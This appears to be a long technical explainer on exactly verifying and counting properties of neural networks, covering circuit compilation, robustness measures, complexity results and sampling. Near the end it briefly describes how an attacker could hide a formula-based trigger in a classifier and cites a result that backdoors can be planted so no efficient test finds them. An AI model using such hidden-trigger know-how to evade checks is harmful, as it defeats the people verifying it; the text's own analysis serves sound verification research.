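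A circuit is deterministic if the parts joined by each "or" are never true together. If it is also decomposable, we can count by taking the share of inputs that make each part true, multiplying these shares at each "and" and adding them at each "or". In Example 1, B ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬C) is true for 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of inputs, and B ∧ ¬C is true for 1/4. The neuron therefore fires on 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2 of inputs, or four out of eight. With the weighted example's probabilities (90%, 50% and 10%), the same calculation gives the 90% found earlier.

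A sentential decision diagram (SDD) has both properties but is more flexible than an OBDD. As *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains, it branches on several variables at once and groups some of their assignments together. Branching on A and B together in Example 1 gives three cases:

- If both are 1, the neuron fires.
- If exactly one is 1, it fires when C is 0.
- If neither is 1, it doesn't fire.

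A tree over the variables determines the grouping, as the variable order does in an OBDD. For a fixed tree, each function again has only one fully simplified SDD, so we can check whether two functions are equivalent by comparing their diagrams. Some functions have SDDs that are exponentially smaller than any of their OBDDs.

### Compiling one neuron

To compile a neuron, we go through its inputs in order and add up the weights of those that are 1. Each node stands for the next input to test and the sum so far. We then merge nodes whose sums lead to the same results.

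For n inputs, the diagram has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. The first k tests can produce at most 2^k different sums, which limits the top half of the diagram. In the bottom half, the m remaining inputs can add at most 2^m different amounts, which divide the possible sums so far into at most 2^m + 1 ranges. All sums in one range lead to the same results. For 20 inputs, this gives a limit of about 3,000 nodes, while a full table has over a million rows. For 256 inputs, the limit is around 2^128, which is too large to be useful.

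There is a better limit when the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W. The running sum then has at most W + 1 possible values, so the diagram has at most on the order of nW nodes. The construction is called pseudo-polynomial because this limit depends on the size of the weights and not only on how many digits they have. Multiplying the weights and threshold in Example 1 by 100 gives weights of 115, 95 and −105 and a threshold of 52. Then W is 315 and nW is 945, although merging leaves only four nodes. Each extra decimal place in the weights would make W about ten times larger.

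Binarized neurons are easier to compile because their weights all have the same size. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compiles the condition "at least k of n statements are true" into a grid of k × (n − k + 1) nodes. Each node records how many more statements must be true and how many more can be false without violating the condition. Example 1 needs a 2 × 2 grid, which matches the diagram above. For 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, the grid has 2,550 nodes.

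### From neurons to a network

To compile a whole network, we combine the neurons' diagrams layer by layer:

1. Compile each first-layer neuron into a diagram over the network's inputs.
2. Compile each second-layer neuron into a diagram that tests the first-layer neurons' outputs.
3. Replace each of those tests with the diagram of the neuron it refers to. If g, p and q are diagrams, "if g then p, otherwise q" becomes (g ∧ p) ∨ (¬g ∧ q), and the program merges nodes as it combines them.
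4. Repeat for the later layers, until the outputs depend only on the network's inputs.

The size can explode in the third step. Combining two OBDDs with s and t nodes can produce up to s × t nodes, and a layer may have a hundred neurons to combine. Merging often keeps the result much smaller, but not always. *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026) notes that almost all Boolean functions need OBDDs of exponential size. These include some simple formulas that join conditions of the form "x or y" with "and". A network can compute such a formula with one hidden neuron per condition and an output neuron that fires when all the hidden neurons do. Each neuron has a tiny OBDD, but for some of these networks no variable order gives a small OBDD for the whole network.

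### Computing model robustness

Model robustness is instance robustness averaged over all inputs. Shi and colleagues compute it from a compiled network without visiting the inputs one by one:

1. Start with the set of all inputs labelled 1, and count them.
2. Keep only the inputs that stay in the current set after any single flip, and count again.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set is empty.
4. Do the same for the inputs labelled 0.
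5. Add up all the counts and divide by the total number of inputs.

If changing an input's label takes r flips, that input is counted exactly r times, so the counts add up to the sum of all the distances. In a circuit, flipping A means swapping A and ¬A wherever they occur. Step 2 joins the current circuit and its n flipped versions with "and".

In Example 1, four inputs make the neuron fire, and only 110 (A = 1, B = 1, C = 0) remains after the first round. The other four don't make it fire, and only 001 remains. No inputs remain after the second round. The model robustness is therefore (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)/8 = 1.25, which agrees with the earlier finding that six inputs need one flip and two need two.

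This calculation can be slow even if the network's circuit is small, because computing model robustness remains hard after compilation. With 256 inputs, each round joins 257 circuits, and the intermediate results can become very large.

### What the digit networks revealed

Shi and colleagues applied the method to small convolutional networks for 256-pixel images, including the two described earlier that tell 1s from 2s. Besides the averages already given, they computed how far each network's most robust image is from a change of label.

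| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Model robustness | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest instance robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness on test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

At least one image keeps its label under the first network no matter which 26 pixels we change, but no image is that robust under the second.

Part of the difference in model robustness may come from how each network divides up images that look like static. A classifier that checks whether at least half of the 256 pixels are white has a model robustness of about 6.9, and a theorem by Lawrence Harper implies that no classifier that splits the images evenly can do noticeably better. The first network can only reach 11.77 if it gives the same label to roughly 90% or more of all images. A classifier can therefore score well on model robustness by giving nearly every image the same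 label, which is of little use for recognising digits.

Real digits are much closer to a change of label than the average over all images suggests, especially for the first network.

### Explanations and the influence of single inputs

We can also use a compiled network to find which features were enough to produce a decision. We start with all the features of an input fixed and free them one at a time. After each step, we check whether the label stays the same for every value of the free features. If it doesn't, we fix that feature again. The result is a sufficient reason from which we can't drop anything, also called a prime implicant explanation. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 in Example 1, we can free A, but then we can free neither B nor C, so one explanation is B = 1 and C = 0. Freeing the features in a different order could give another.

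The three-pixel rule for the network that tells 0s from 1s is an explanation of this kind. It therefore takes at most three whitened pixels to turn any image labelled 1 into one labelled 0, so no image labelled 1 has an instance robustness above 3.

Two further queries concern a single input. An input is irrelevant if the circuit computes the same function whether that input is set to 0 or 1. Irrelevant inputs don't appear in a fully simplified OBDD. An input is monotone if changing it from 0 to 1 can move the label in only one direction. To check this, we look for a setting of the other inputs where the change moves the label the other way. In a single neuron, the sign of the weight determines the direction, but in a deeper network an input may push either way depending on the other inputs. Shi and colleagues found pixels in their digit networks that never affect the label, and others that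 only push it towards one digit. Testing on sample images could suggest either property but not prove it.

Compiled circuits also make it faster to compute Shap scores, which divide the credit for a decision among the features. Each score averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features, which is usually slow to compute. With a deterministic and decomposable circuit, the computation takes polynomial time. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) uses this method to compute scores for binary networks.

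### Larger binarized networks

An earlier method learned a network's diagram by repeatedly using a SAT solver to find inputs where a proposed diagram and the network gave different outputs. It was slow even for networks with five hidden neurons. BDD4BNN, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, builds the diagrams directly from the neurons. Its successor, BNNQuanalyst (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*), also splits the work across many processor threads. On one 64-pixel image of a smiley face, the learning method took more than seven hours to cover all versions with up to five flipped pixels, and BNNQuanalyst took about a tenth of a second.

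Both tools build a separate diagram for each label. The table shows results for BNNQuanalyst, run with 39 threads, on digit classifiers when the domain is all possible inputs. The last column is the number of possible inputs divided by the number of nodes.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Time | Nodes in all diagrams | Inputs per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 0.26 s | 16,834 | 3.9 |
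| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 0.96 s | 19,535 | 3.4 |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 13.06 s | 5,071,376 | 6.6 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 110.8 s | 153,448,311 | 448 |
| 64 | 10 | over 8 h | – | – |

For the three smallest networks, the diagrams are hardly more compact than a list of all inputs with their labels. The network with 36 inputs compresses better, but its test accuracy is only 27% on a task with ten labels. Compiling a fully connected network over its whole domain is therefore still limited to networks too small to be useful digit classifiers.

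The tools handle much larger networks when the domain is a small neighbourhood of one image. They first compile the neighbourhood, then compute which output patterns the first layer can produce on it. They compile the second layer only for those patterns, and repeat the process for each later layer. On a network with 100 inputs and two flips allowed, this reduced the time from more than eight hours to 0.42 seconds on one thread.

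The largest network they compiled this way has 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 50 neurons and a test accuracy of 87%. For neighbourhoods of up to five flips, compilation averaged 272 seconds with 39 threads. Each neighbourhood contains about 2.5 trillion images, so running the network on all of them would take about four weeks at a million images per second. Layer width affected compilation time more than the number of inputs did. A network with only 100 inputs but a hidden layer of 100 neurons took 734 seconds.

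Once the diagrams exist, further queries are fast. For one network with 100 inputs and up to four flips, a sequential version of the tool averaged 1,285 seconds per image, and counting the inputs with a changed label took less than five of those seconds. The separate diagrams also show which wrong labels occur. Around one image of a 5, the only wrong label that a 784-input network in the BDD4BNN study gave was 3. To extend a neighbourhood by one flip, the tool compiles only the newly added images and joins the result to the existing diagrams.

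### Checking the approximate counts

Exact counts can also be used to check NPAQ, the approximate counter of Baluta and colleagues. The 2021 study found that only 89 of 115 NPAQ estimates (77%) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count, below the guaranteed 80%. However, NPAQ counted images whose label differed from the network's label for the original image, while BDD4BNN counted those whose label differed from the correct one. These counts differ whenever the network misclassifies the original image.

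The BNNQuanalyst study used the same definition for both tools and found that NPAQ's average counts were only 0.6% to 7.4% too high. This supports the earlier impression that NPAQ's estimates are much more accurate than it guarantees. BNNQuanalyst was often hundreds of times faster, and it solved all 360 queries, while NPAQ ran out of time on 66.

For a single query, solving from scratch can still be the better choice. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues built a solver and an approximate counter that uses random parity constraints. Both handle binarized neurons without translating them into clauses. They produced results with independently checkable certificates for 99% of the existence queries that had no solution and 86% of the counting queries, compared with 62% and 4% for the best earlier tools. Certificates are also an advantage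 over the compilation tools above, where a bug could affect every answer read from the circuit.

### Making compilation easier

One way around the difficulty is to train neurons that are easy to compile. *On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations* (Kennedy, Kindo and Choi, 2023) does this by restricting each neuron's weights to whole numbers with a limited total size, which guarantees the neuron a small OBDD. Finding the best such weights by fitting the labels directly, as ordinary training does, is NP-hard. The paper instead trains each neuron generatively, by modelling how the inputs are distributed for each label, which takes pseudo-polynomial time. The OBDD for the whole network can still be large.

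Compilation can also be stopped before it is complete. Borowski and Choi (2023), in *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron*, gradually tighten an inner bound, which contains only inputs that make the neuron fire, and an outer bound, which contains all of them. In Example 1, A = 1 and B = 1 is sufficient for firing and covers two inputs, while A = 0 and B = 0 is sufficient for not firing and rules out two others. The neuron therefore fires on between two and six inputs, and adding more sufficient reasons narrows the range to exactly four. Boyce and Choi (2025) continue this work in *Anytime Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDS*.

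*Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang, 2025) proves a theorem that helps explain which networks compile well. It considers a list of constraints that must all hold, and a graph that links each constraint to its variables. If each constraint has a narrow OBDD for every order of its variables, the time to compile the list is exponential only in the graph's treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree.

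The theorem isn't specific to neural networks, but a binarized network can be written as such a list, with one constraint per neuron. In a fully connected layer, every neuron is linked to every input, so the treewidth is at least the number of neurons or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. The neurons' diagrams also get wider as the number of inputs grows. In a convolutional layer, each neuron is linked to only a small patch of the image, which keeps its diagram narrow and can keep the treewidth lower. This may be why Shi and colleagues could compile networks with 256 inputs over all possible images, while BNNQuanalyst failed on a fully connected network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues' networks appear to be the largest compiled over a whole domain so far, and they distinguish only two digits.

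## How hard the queries are in theory

Exact methods for all four queries work well on some networks and fail on others that look no harder. Complexity theory explains part of this by describing how solving time grows in the worst case. A problem is hard for a class such as NP if we can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for it would solve them all. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P and NP differ, as nearly all researchers believe, no NP-complete or coNP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method. The class PP contains problems that ask whether more than half of all candidate certificates are valid.

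The table lists the main results and their sources. Results marked "From 3-SAT" follow from the constructions explained below. The theorem on epsilon-equivalence comes from *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021).

| Query | Binary network | ReLU network, one hidden layer | ReLU network, two or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any input have the property? | NP-complete, from 3-SAT | NP-complete, from 3-SAT | NP-complete, Katz and colleagues |
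| Does every input within a given distance keep the label? | coNP-complete, from 3-SAT | coNP-complete, from 3-SAT | coNP-complete, from 3-SAT |
| Functional equivalence | coNP-complete, from 3-SAT | in P, Stargalla and colleagues | coNP-complete, Stargalla and colleagues |
| Top-1 equivalence | same as functional | coNP-complete, from 3-SAT | coNP-complete, Teuber and colleagues |
| Epsilon-equivalence | same as functional, for ε below 1 | coNP-complete, from 3-SAT | coNP-complete, *Geometric Path Enumeration* |
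| How many inputs have the property? | #P-complete, from 3-SAT | #P-complete on 0/1 inputs, from 3-SAT | #P-complete on rounded inputs, Marzari and colleagues |
| Model robustness | PP-hard, from 3-SAT | – | – |
| How many linear regions? | – | #P-complete by activation pattern, Stargalla and colleagues | NP-hard even to approximate under four of six definitions, Stargalla and colleagues |

### Formulas inside binary networks

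3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment makes a Boolean formula true, when each clause contains at most three variables or negated variables. It is NP-complete, and a binary network can represent such a formula. The clause (A ∨ B ∨ ¬C) becomes a neuron that fires when A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 1, and the output neuron fires when all the clause neurons do. The network therefore outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable, which makes the existence query NP-complete. Counting the inputs with output 1 means counting satisfying assignments, the standard #P-complete problem. The network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so equivalence is coNP-complete.

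The instance robustness query, deciding whether an input's robustness exceeds a given number, is coNP-complete. To show that it is coNP-hard, we reduce from unsatisfiability. We first evaluate the formula with every variable set to 0. If it is true, the formula is satisfiable. If not, the all-zero input has label 0, and it keeps that label under any number of flips exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The query is in coNP because an input with a different label, reached within the given number of flips, proves that the answer is no.

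Model robustness needs a different construction, because it is an average over all inputs. Given a formula with n variables, we build a network as follows:

1. Use 3n input bits, with three copies of each variable.
2. Give an input label 1 if it has an odd number of 1s, and label 0 otherwise. Any single flip changes the label, so every input has robustness 1.
3. Reverse the label of each input whose copies all agree and whose variables satisfy the formula.

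A reversed input has the same label as all its neighbours, so its robustness is 2. Any two reversed inputs differ in at least three bits, so every other input still has robustness 1. The model robustness is therefore 1 plus the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^(3n). For the one-variable formula A, only the input 111 has its label reversed, so the model robustness is 9/8. Comparing the model robustness with a suitable threshold decides whether more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula, which is the standard PP-complete problem. A polynomial-size network of step neurons can compute all three steps.

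Some queries are hard even for single neurons, if the weights have many digits. Two neurons with the same whole-number weights, one with threshold t and the other with t + 1, disagree exactly where the weighted sum equals t. Deciding whether such an input exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. We could also decide this by counting the inputs on which each neuron fires and comparing the two counts. A polynomial-time method for compiling every neuron into an OBDD, or into any other circuit that allows fast counting, would therefore prove that P = NP. The fast constructions described earlier do not prove this because they apply to small whole-number weights.

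### Forcing real inputs to 0 or 1

A ReLU network can also represent a formula, but its inputs may take values such as 1/2. Suppose we give each clause the penalty ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals), where a literal is x for a variable and 1 − x for its negation. On 0/1 inputs, the penalty is 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one. But the formula

(x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x1 ∨ ¬x2) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2)

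is unsatisfiable, and yet it has no penalty at (1/2, 1/2), where the literals of every clause add up to 1. Stargalla and colleagues solve this problem with a small gadget for each input:

τ(x) = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 2).

This equals minus the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. It is 0 at those two points and negative everywhere else. For 3-SAT, a slightly simplified version of their network is

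h(x) = 1/4 + τ(x1) + … + τ(xn) − (the sum of all clause penalties).

There are three cases:

- At a satisfying assignment, the gadgets and penalties are all 0, so h = 1/4.
- If some input is at least 1/4 away from both 0 and 1, its gadget contributes −1/4 or less, so h is at most 0.
- Otherwise, we round every input to 0 or 1. If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, each of its literals, of which there are at most three, is below 1/4 at x. The penalty is then more than 1/4, so h is negative.

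So h is positive somewhere exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the formula above, h(1/2, 1/2) = 1/4 − 1 = −3/4.

Since h has only one hidden layer, the existence query and the robustness query are both NP-hard even at that depth. For robustness, the cube on which all inputs run from 0 to 1 is the max-norm ball of radius 1/2 around its centre, and h is negative at the centre. If the label is positive when h > 0, every point in the ball has the same label as the centre exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

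### Why equivalence is easy with one hidden layer

It is hard to decide whether h is ever positive, but easy to decide whether it is zero everywhere. Two networks with one hidden layer are functionally equivalent when their difference is zero everywhere, and this difference is itself a network with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues test it as follows:

1. Group the hidden neurons that switch on or off along the same hyperplane (a point for one input, a line for two).
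2. For each group, add up the changes in slope that its neurons cause at the hyperplane.
3. If any total is not zero, the difference bends there, so it isn't zero everywhere.
4. If all the totals are zero, the difference is affine. With n inputs, evaluate it at n + 1 points that don't lie on a common hyperplane. It is zero everywhere exactly when it is zero at all of them.

For example, ReLU(x1) and ½·ReLU(2·x1) both change slope by 1 at x1 = 0, so their difference passes the test. The retrained version of Example 2 has ReLU(0.95·x2) in place of ReLU(x2), so its slope changes by 0.95 instead of 1 and the networks are not equivalent. The last step is necessary because ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) equals x1, which has no bend but is not zero.

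This result is compatible with the hardness of verification on a box. The equivalence test also works on a box if we ignore hyperplanes that miss its interior, so the difference lies in the property being checked. Functional equivalence is an equation, and it requires the neurons on each hyperplane to cancel separately. Checking whether h is ever positive involves an inequality, and to settle it we have to know how all the neurons' contributions add up at a single point.

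A second hidden layer can turn the inequality h ≤ 0 into an equation, because ReLU(h) is zero everywhere exactly when h is never positive. Checking whether ReLU(h) equals a network that always outputs 0 is therefore coNP-hard. Adding layers that pass the value on unchanged extends the result to every fixed depth of two or more hidden layers. An activation pattern certifies a "no" answer if its region has positive volume and its affine function isn't zero.

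Deciding the looser notions of equivalence means checking inequalities, so it is hard with one hidden layer. For top-1 equivalence, suppose one network always chooses label A, and the other gives A the score 0 and B the score h, with ties going to A. The two networks agree on every input exactly when h is never positive. For epsilon-equivalence on the cube, we can compute a number M such that h never falls below −M. Then h is never positive exactly when it is always within M of the constant −M.

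Functional equivalence with one hidden layer also becomes hard if the inputs can only be 0 or 1. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with three hidden neurons and a 0/1 output always outputs 0 on such inputs. The proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Three neurons can form a spike, ReLU(s + 1) − 2·ReLU(s) + ReLU(s − 1), which is positive only for s between −1 and 1. If each 0/1 input assigns a number to a group and s is the difference between the groups' sums, then s is a whole number and the spike is positive only for an equal split. Deciding whether the network always outputs 0 therefore means deciding whether an equal split exists. If the inputs could be any real numbers, the answer would be easy to find, because some input always makes the spike positive.

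### A polynomial-time test for most narrow networks

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a polynomial-time equivalence test for many networks with two hidden layers. (The "three layers" in the title include the output layer.) The test requires a bottleneck, which means that the first hidden layer has no more neurons than there are inputs. It also requires the weights to be generic, which rules out accidental alignments and cancellations. Almost all choices of weights are generic.

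The test relies on a complete description of how different weights can give the same function. We can always reorder the neurons in a layer, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. A few other cases are less obvious. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5) both equal ReLU(x − 1). The outer neuron is off when the inner one switches, so we can move the inner switching point without changing the output. Such cases are rare in wider networks. If both hidden layers have 20 neurons and there are at least 20 inputs, a bound by Gegenfurtner and colleagues implies that only reordering and rescaling are possible for more than 99.99% of weight settings by volume.

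The networks built from formulas meet neither condition. The gadgets alone need four first-layer neurons per input, and many of those neurons switch along parallel hyperplanes. The hardness theorem and the fast test therefore apply to different networks. The fast test is of limited use to engineers because it doesn't check epsilon-equivalence or top-1 equivalence.

### What counting means for real inputs

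Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete. The theorem applies to rounded inputs, because the answer to a #P problem must be a whole number. Their proof reduces 3-SAT to this problem so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input. The count depends on how finely the inputs are rounded. With two inputs, one more decimal place multiplies the number of points by about a hundred, although the violation rate may hardly change.

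If we measure volume instead, the answer is generally not a whole number, so the problem can't be #P-complete in the strict sense. It can still be #P-hard, as we can see from a network that Stargalla and colleagues designed for another purpose. This network has three hidden layers and is positive only in small diamond-shaped zones, one around each satisfying assignment. The zones all have the same known volume, so dividing the total positive volume by the volume of one zone gives the number of satisfying assignments.

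This reduction was originally designed to study how hard it is to count linear regions. If a region is a maximal connected open set on which the function is affine, each satisfying assignment adds exactly 2^n regions. An unsatisfiable formula therefore gives one region, and a satisfiable one gives at least 2^n + 1. This makes it NP-hard even to estimate the number of regions to within a factor of 2^n for networks with three or more hidden layers.

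That result applies to the four definitions that depend only on the function. Counting activation patterns exactly is #P-complete even with one hidden layer, since it amounts to counting the pieces into which hyperplanes cut the input space. But the count needs little memory, because a program can check the possible patterns one at a time and keep only a running total.

### Restrictions that do not help

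*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proved that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per hidden layer. The networks' depth has to grow with the formula.

Their proof encodes an assignment in the digits of one number. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for "true" and 3 for "false", so the assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131, which is 29/64. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid codes, so a continuous function can extract the first digit by changing its value only inside a gap. The network extracts the digits one by one and checks the clauses. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, so another part of the network, two neurons wide, computes an error that is zero only very close to the 2^n valid codes.

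With one neuron per layer, verification is in P. With two or three neurons per layer and arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, its complexity is open. Bournez and colleagues also prove that a counting version is #P-complete at width 3, but only when inputs are restricted to valid codes.

Verification is also hard for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verifying these networks with a small tolerance is NP-complete when they are six neurons wide. They also study ReLU networks of width 4 that repeatedly take their own output as input, much like a controller whose actions affect its later inputs. If the number of rounds is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether such a network ever reaches a given set of outputs.

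If both the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, enumerating the linear regions takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there can be about 79 million regions for five inputs and about 19 trillion for ten. A running time such as 2^d · n^3, for d inputs and n neurons, would be much better because d affects only a separate factor and not the exponent of n. Problems that have such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable.

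*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unlikely. Even with one hidden layer, deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard when d is the parameter. W[1]-hard problems, such as finding k points in a graph that are all linked to each other, probably have no such algorithm. Each additional hidden layer moves the hardness result up by one class, to W[2], W[3] and so on, which contain problems that are presumably harder still.

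### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

An NP-hardness proof does not show whether the best algorithm needs about 2^n steps or far fewer, such as 2^√n. To get more precise lower bounds, researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) time.

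OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute ETH, but it also eventually exceeds any fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99.

As a result, two lower bounds for networks are no longer supported. Stargalla and colleagues had used ETH to show that no algorithm can count the regions of a network with n inputs and two or more hidden layers in 2^o(n) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Froese and colleagues had used it to argue that enumerating regions is essentially the best way to verify a network with few inputs. The reductions in both papers are still correct, but the bounds also depend on ETH, which is now known to be false.

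The NP-, coNP- and #P-hardness results don't depend on ETH, so they still hold, as do the results about W[1] and the classes above it. ETH implies that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, but its failure doesn't imply that they are. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] to recover some of the bounds that relied on ETH.

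Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older assumption, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990. It rules out algorithms that solve every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, and many old lower bounds still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent. For instance, because the reduction above uses one network input per variable, under the hypothesis no algorithm can decide equivalence for networks with two hidden layers and n inputs in 2^(n^0.99) time.

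The bound on enumeration needs a different assumption. Molter describes a hypothesis by Stefan Szeider about finding linked points in a square grid. This hypothesis would restore the bound for networks of fixed depth, because the number of inputs in the reduction by Froese and colleagues is proportional to the number of linked points sought.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't by itself make network queries faster to answer. The hardness proofs translate formulas into networks, but using a 3-SAT algorithm on a query requires the opposite translation, which adds variables. The sequential counter described earlier needed about 5,000 extra variables for a single neuron with 100 inputs. Trying every input takes 2^100 evaluations, so a 3-SAT algorithm would have to run in about 2^(n/50) steps on n variables to match it.

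The new algorithms also bring no gain on formulas of any usable size. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that even an improved version of Anthropic's method would beat the best earlier algorithms only on formulas with at least about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The analysis also rules out any gain below about 2^6000 variables for a family of algorithms built in the same way. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this family, but its main version is no better than exhaustive search below about 2^(10.9 billion) variables. The largest formula in the NPAQ tests had only about 2^22 variables.

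### Why worst-case hardness predicts run time poorly

The hardness proofs need only one family of difficult networks, constructed from formulas. Training doesn't aim to produce such networks. Stargalla and colleagues mention evidence that trained networks have fewer linear regions than the worst case, which might allow faster algorithms. But having few regions doesn't guarantee that a query is easy. Under the definitions of a region that depend only on the function, the network for an unsatisfiable formula has just one region, and proving this can be very hard.

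The input domain often matters more than network size. If k neurons are unstable on the domain, a solver has at most 2^k cases to check, and k can be small even in a very large network. This helps explain the good results on the largest network in the 2026 competition.

Problems in the same complexity class can also differ in how hard they are in practice. Epsilon-equivalence and top-1 equivalence are both coNP-complete, but tracking the difference between two networks helped a great deal with epsilon-equivalence and not at all with top-1 equivalence.

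Worst-case results matter more when someone designs a network to resist analysis. A formula with only a few hundred variables can be very hard for a SAT solver, and the construction above turns it into a ReLU network with one input per variable. An attacker could add such a network to an ordinary classifier so that the label changes only on inputs that satisfy the formula. A verifier's good results on trained networks would then not predict how long it needs to find such an input.

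## Exact queries compared with sampling and with bounds

Exact queries can take exponential time, so engineers often instead run the network on random inputs, attack it, or compute bounds without splitting the problem into cases. These methods handle much larger networks, but they give different kinds of answer.

We can compare exact queries, sampling and bounds on Example 2, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1, with a positive label when f is at least 0. The point (−0.1, −0.1) has a negative label. Can the label change if each input moves by at most 0.7? Each input then ranges from −0.8 to 0.6, and the label is positive only in the small corner of this square where x1 + x2 is at least 1.

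- **Complete search** returns a counterexample such as (0.6, 0.6), where f = 0.2. If the label never changed, the search would end in a proof.
- **Bound propagation** finds that neither ReLU exceeds 0.6, so f is at most 0.2. This limit is correct, but it is above 0, so the answer is "unknown". If each input may move by only 0.5, the limit drops to −0.2, which proves that the label stays the same. Bounds like these can confirm robustness but can't refute it.
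- **Random sampling** finds that about 1% of the points have a positive label. This is an estimate with a margin of error, and it applies to points drawn uniformly from the square.
- **A gradient attack** moves the input in the direction that raises f fastest. At (−0.1, −0.1) both neurons are off and f is flat, so the attack has no direction to follow. From a random starting point it succeeds only if both inputs are positive there, which happens about 18% of the time. A failed attack proves nothing.

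### What sampling can estimate

Suppose we draw n inputs independently from a distribution and record the share that violate a property. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this share differs from the true violation rate by more than t is at most 2·e^(−2nt²). For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, we need n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,450 samples. Halving the error requires four times as many samples.

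The formula doesn't depend on the number of input variables, because each sample contributes only a yes or a no. So 18,450 samples are enough both for Example 2 and for a photograph classifier with 150,528 inputs.

Sampling can be the better way to estimate a violation rate even when a network has few inputs, where methods that cut the domain into boxes work best. On ACAS Xu network 4,9, which has a violation rate of 0.15%, the exact count took over 12 hours, and PV's bounds were still 0.08% and 0.29% after one hour. A million random samples would contain about 1,500 violations and give the rate to within about 0.008 percentage points with 95% confidence. That takes roughly 13 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. The exact count and PV's bounds are worth the extra time only if we need certainty.

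The same arithmetic applies to approximate counting. By default, NPAQ, the counter of Baluta and colleagues, guarantees an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% probability. On one census classifier, it took about 16 minutes at this setting to estimate how many inputs have a higher predicted income when only the gender changes. Tightening the factor to 1.1 raised the time to 3.2 hours and changed the estimate by about 9%. If the true share is 2%, about 300 random inputs are enough for the looser guarantee and about 9,000 for the tighter one. Sampling is clearly better for shares this large.

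Baluta and colleagues' case for NPAQ is strongest for small counts. They point out that no sampling scheme can guarantee a small relative error in polynomial time for every network unless NP = RP, where RP is a class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve. Such a scheme would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, which would solve 3-SAT. NPAQ avoids this difficulty by calling a SAT solver, which may take exponential time. In the tests, NPAQ's running time hardly depended on how common the property was, whereas sampling needs more samples as the property becomes rarer.

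### Failures too rare to sample

If a fraction p of inputs violate a property, n random inputs all miss the violations with probability (1 − p)^n. If one input in a million violates the property, this probability falls to 5% after about three million samples. Estimating the violation rate to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 380 million samples.

Three million samples without a violation therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. A system that makes a billion decisions could still fail up to a thousand times. Sampling will almost certainly not find a trigger that works on one image in 2^100. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can add a backdoor so that no efficient test that only runs the network can find an input on which the backdoored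 network differs from the original.

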